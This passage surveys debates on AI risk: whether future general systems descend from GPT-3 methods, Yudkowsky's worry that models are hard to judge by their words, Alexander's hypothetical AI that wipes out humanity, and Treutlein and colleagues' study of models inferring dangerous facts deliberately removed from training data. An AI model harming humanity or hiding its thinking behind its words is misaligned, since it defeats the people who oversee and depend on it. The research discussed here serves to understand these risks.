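The answer also affects how much researchers can learn about dangerous systems by studying present ones. Alexander gave a 90 per cent probability that the first system most people agree is general will descend in some important way from the methods behind GPT-3. If it does, experiments on language models should be at least partly relevant to it. If general intelligence needs several new ideas, as Benson-Tilsen believes, a method that makes a language model behave well may fail on a system that forms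 its own concepts. Yudkowsky expects a system trained to predict people to think differently from them, which would make even today's models hard to judge by their words.

Pinker thinks the dangers depend on what each system does. A system built to replace workers may cause unemployment, and one built to deceive may help criminals, so each hazard needs its own remedy. Alexander thought that a system might be dangerous on a much larger scale without thinking as people do. To illustrate this, he imagined an AI that wipes out humanity, and alien archaeologists who later study it and conclude that it only matched patterns from the lives of Caesar and Alexander the Great.

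Treutlein and colleagues had a more immediate concern, that a developer might remove dangerous facts from the training data, such as how to make a biological weapon, but leave clues to them scattered through other documents. A model that can infer a hidden city from distances might also infer some of those facts, even though no document states them. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were too unreliable to do this in realistic cases, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both.
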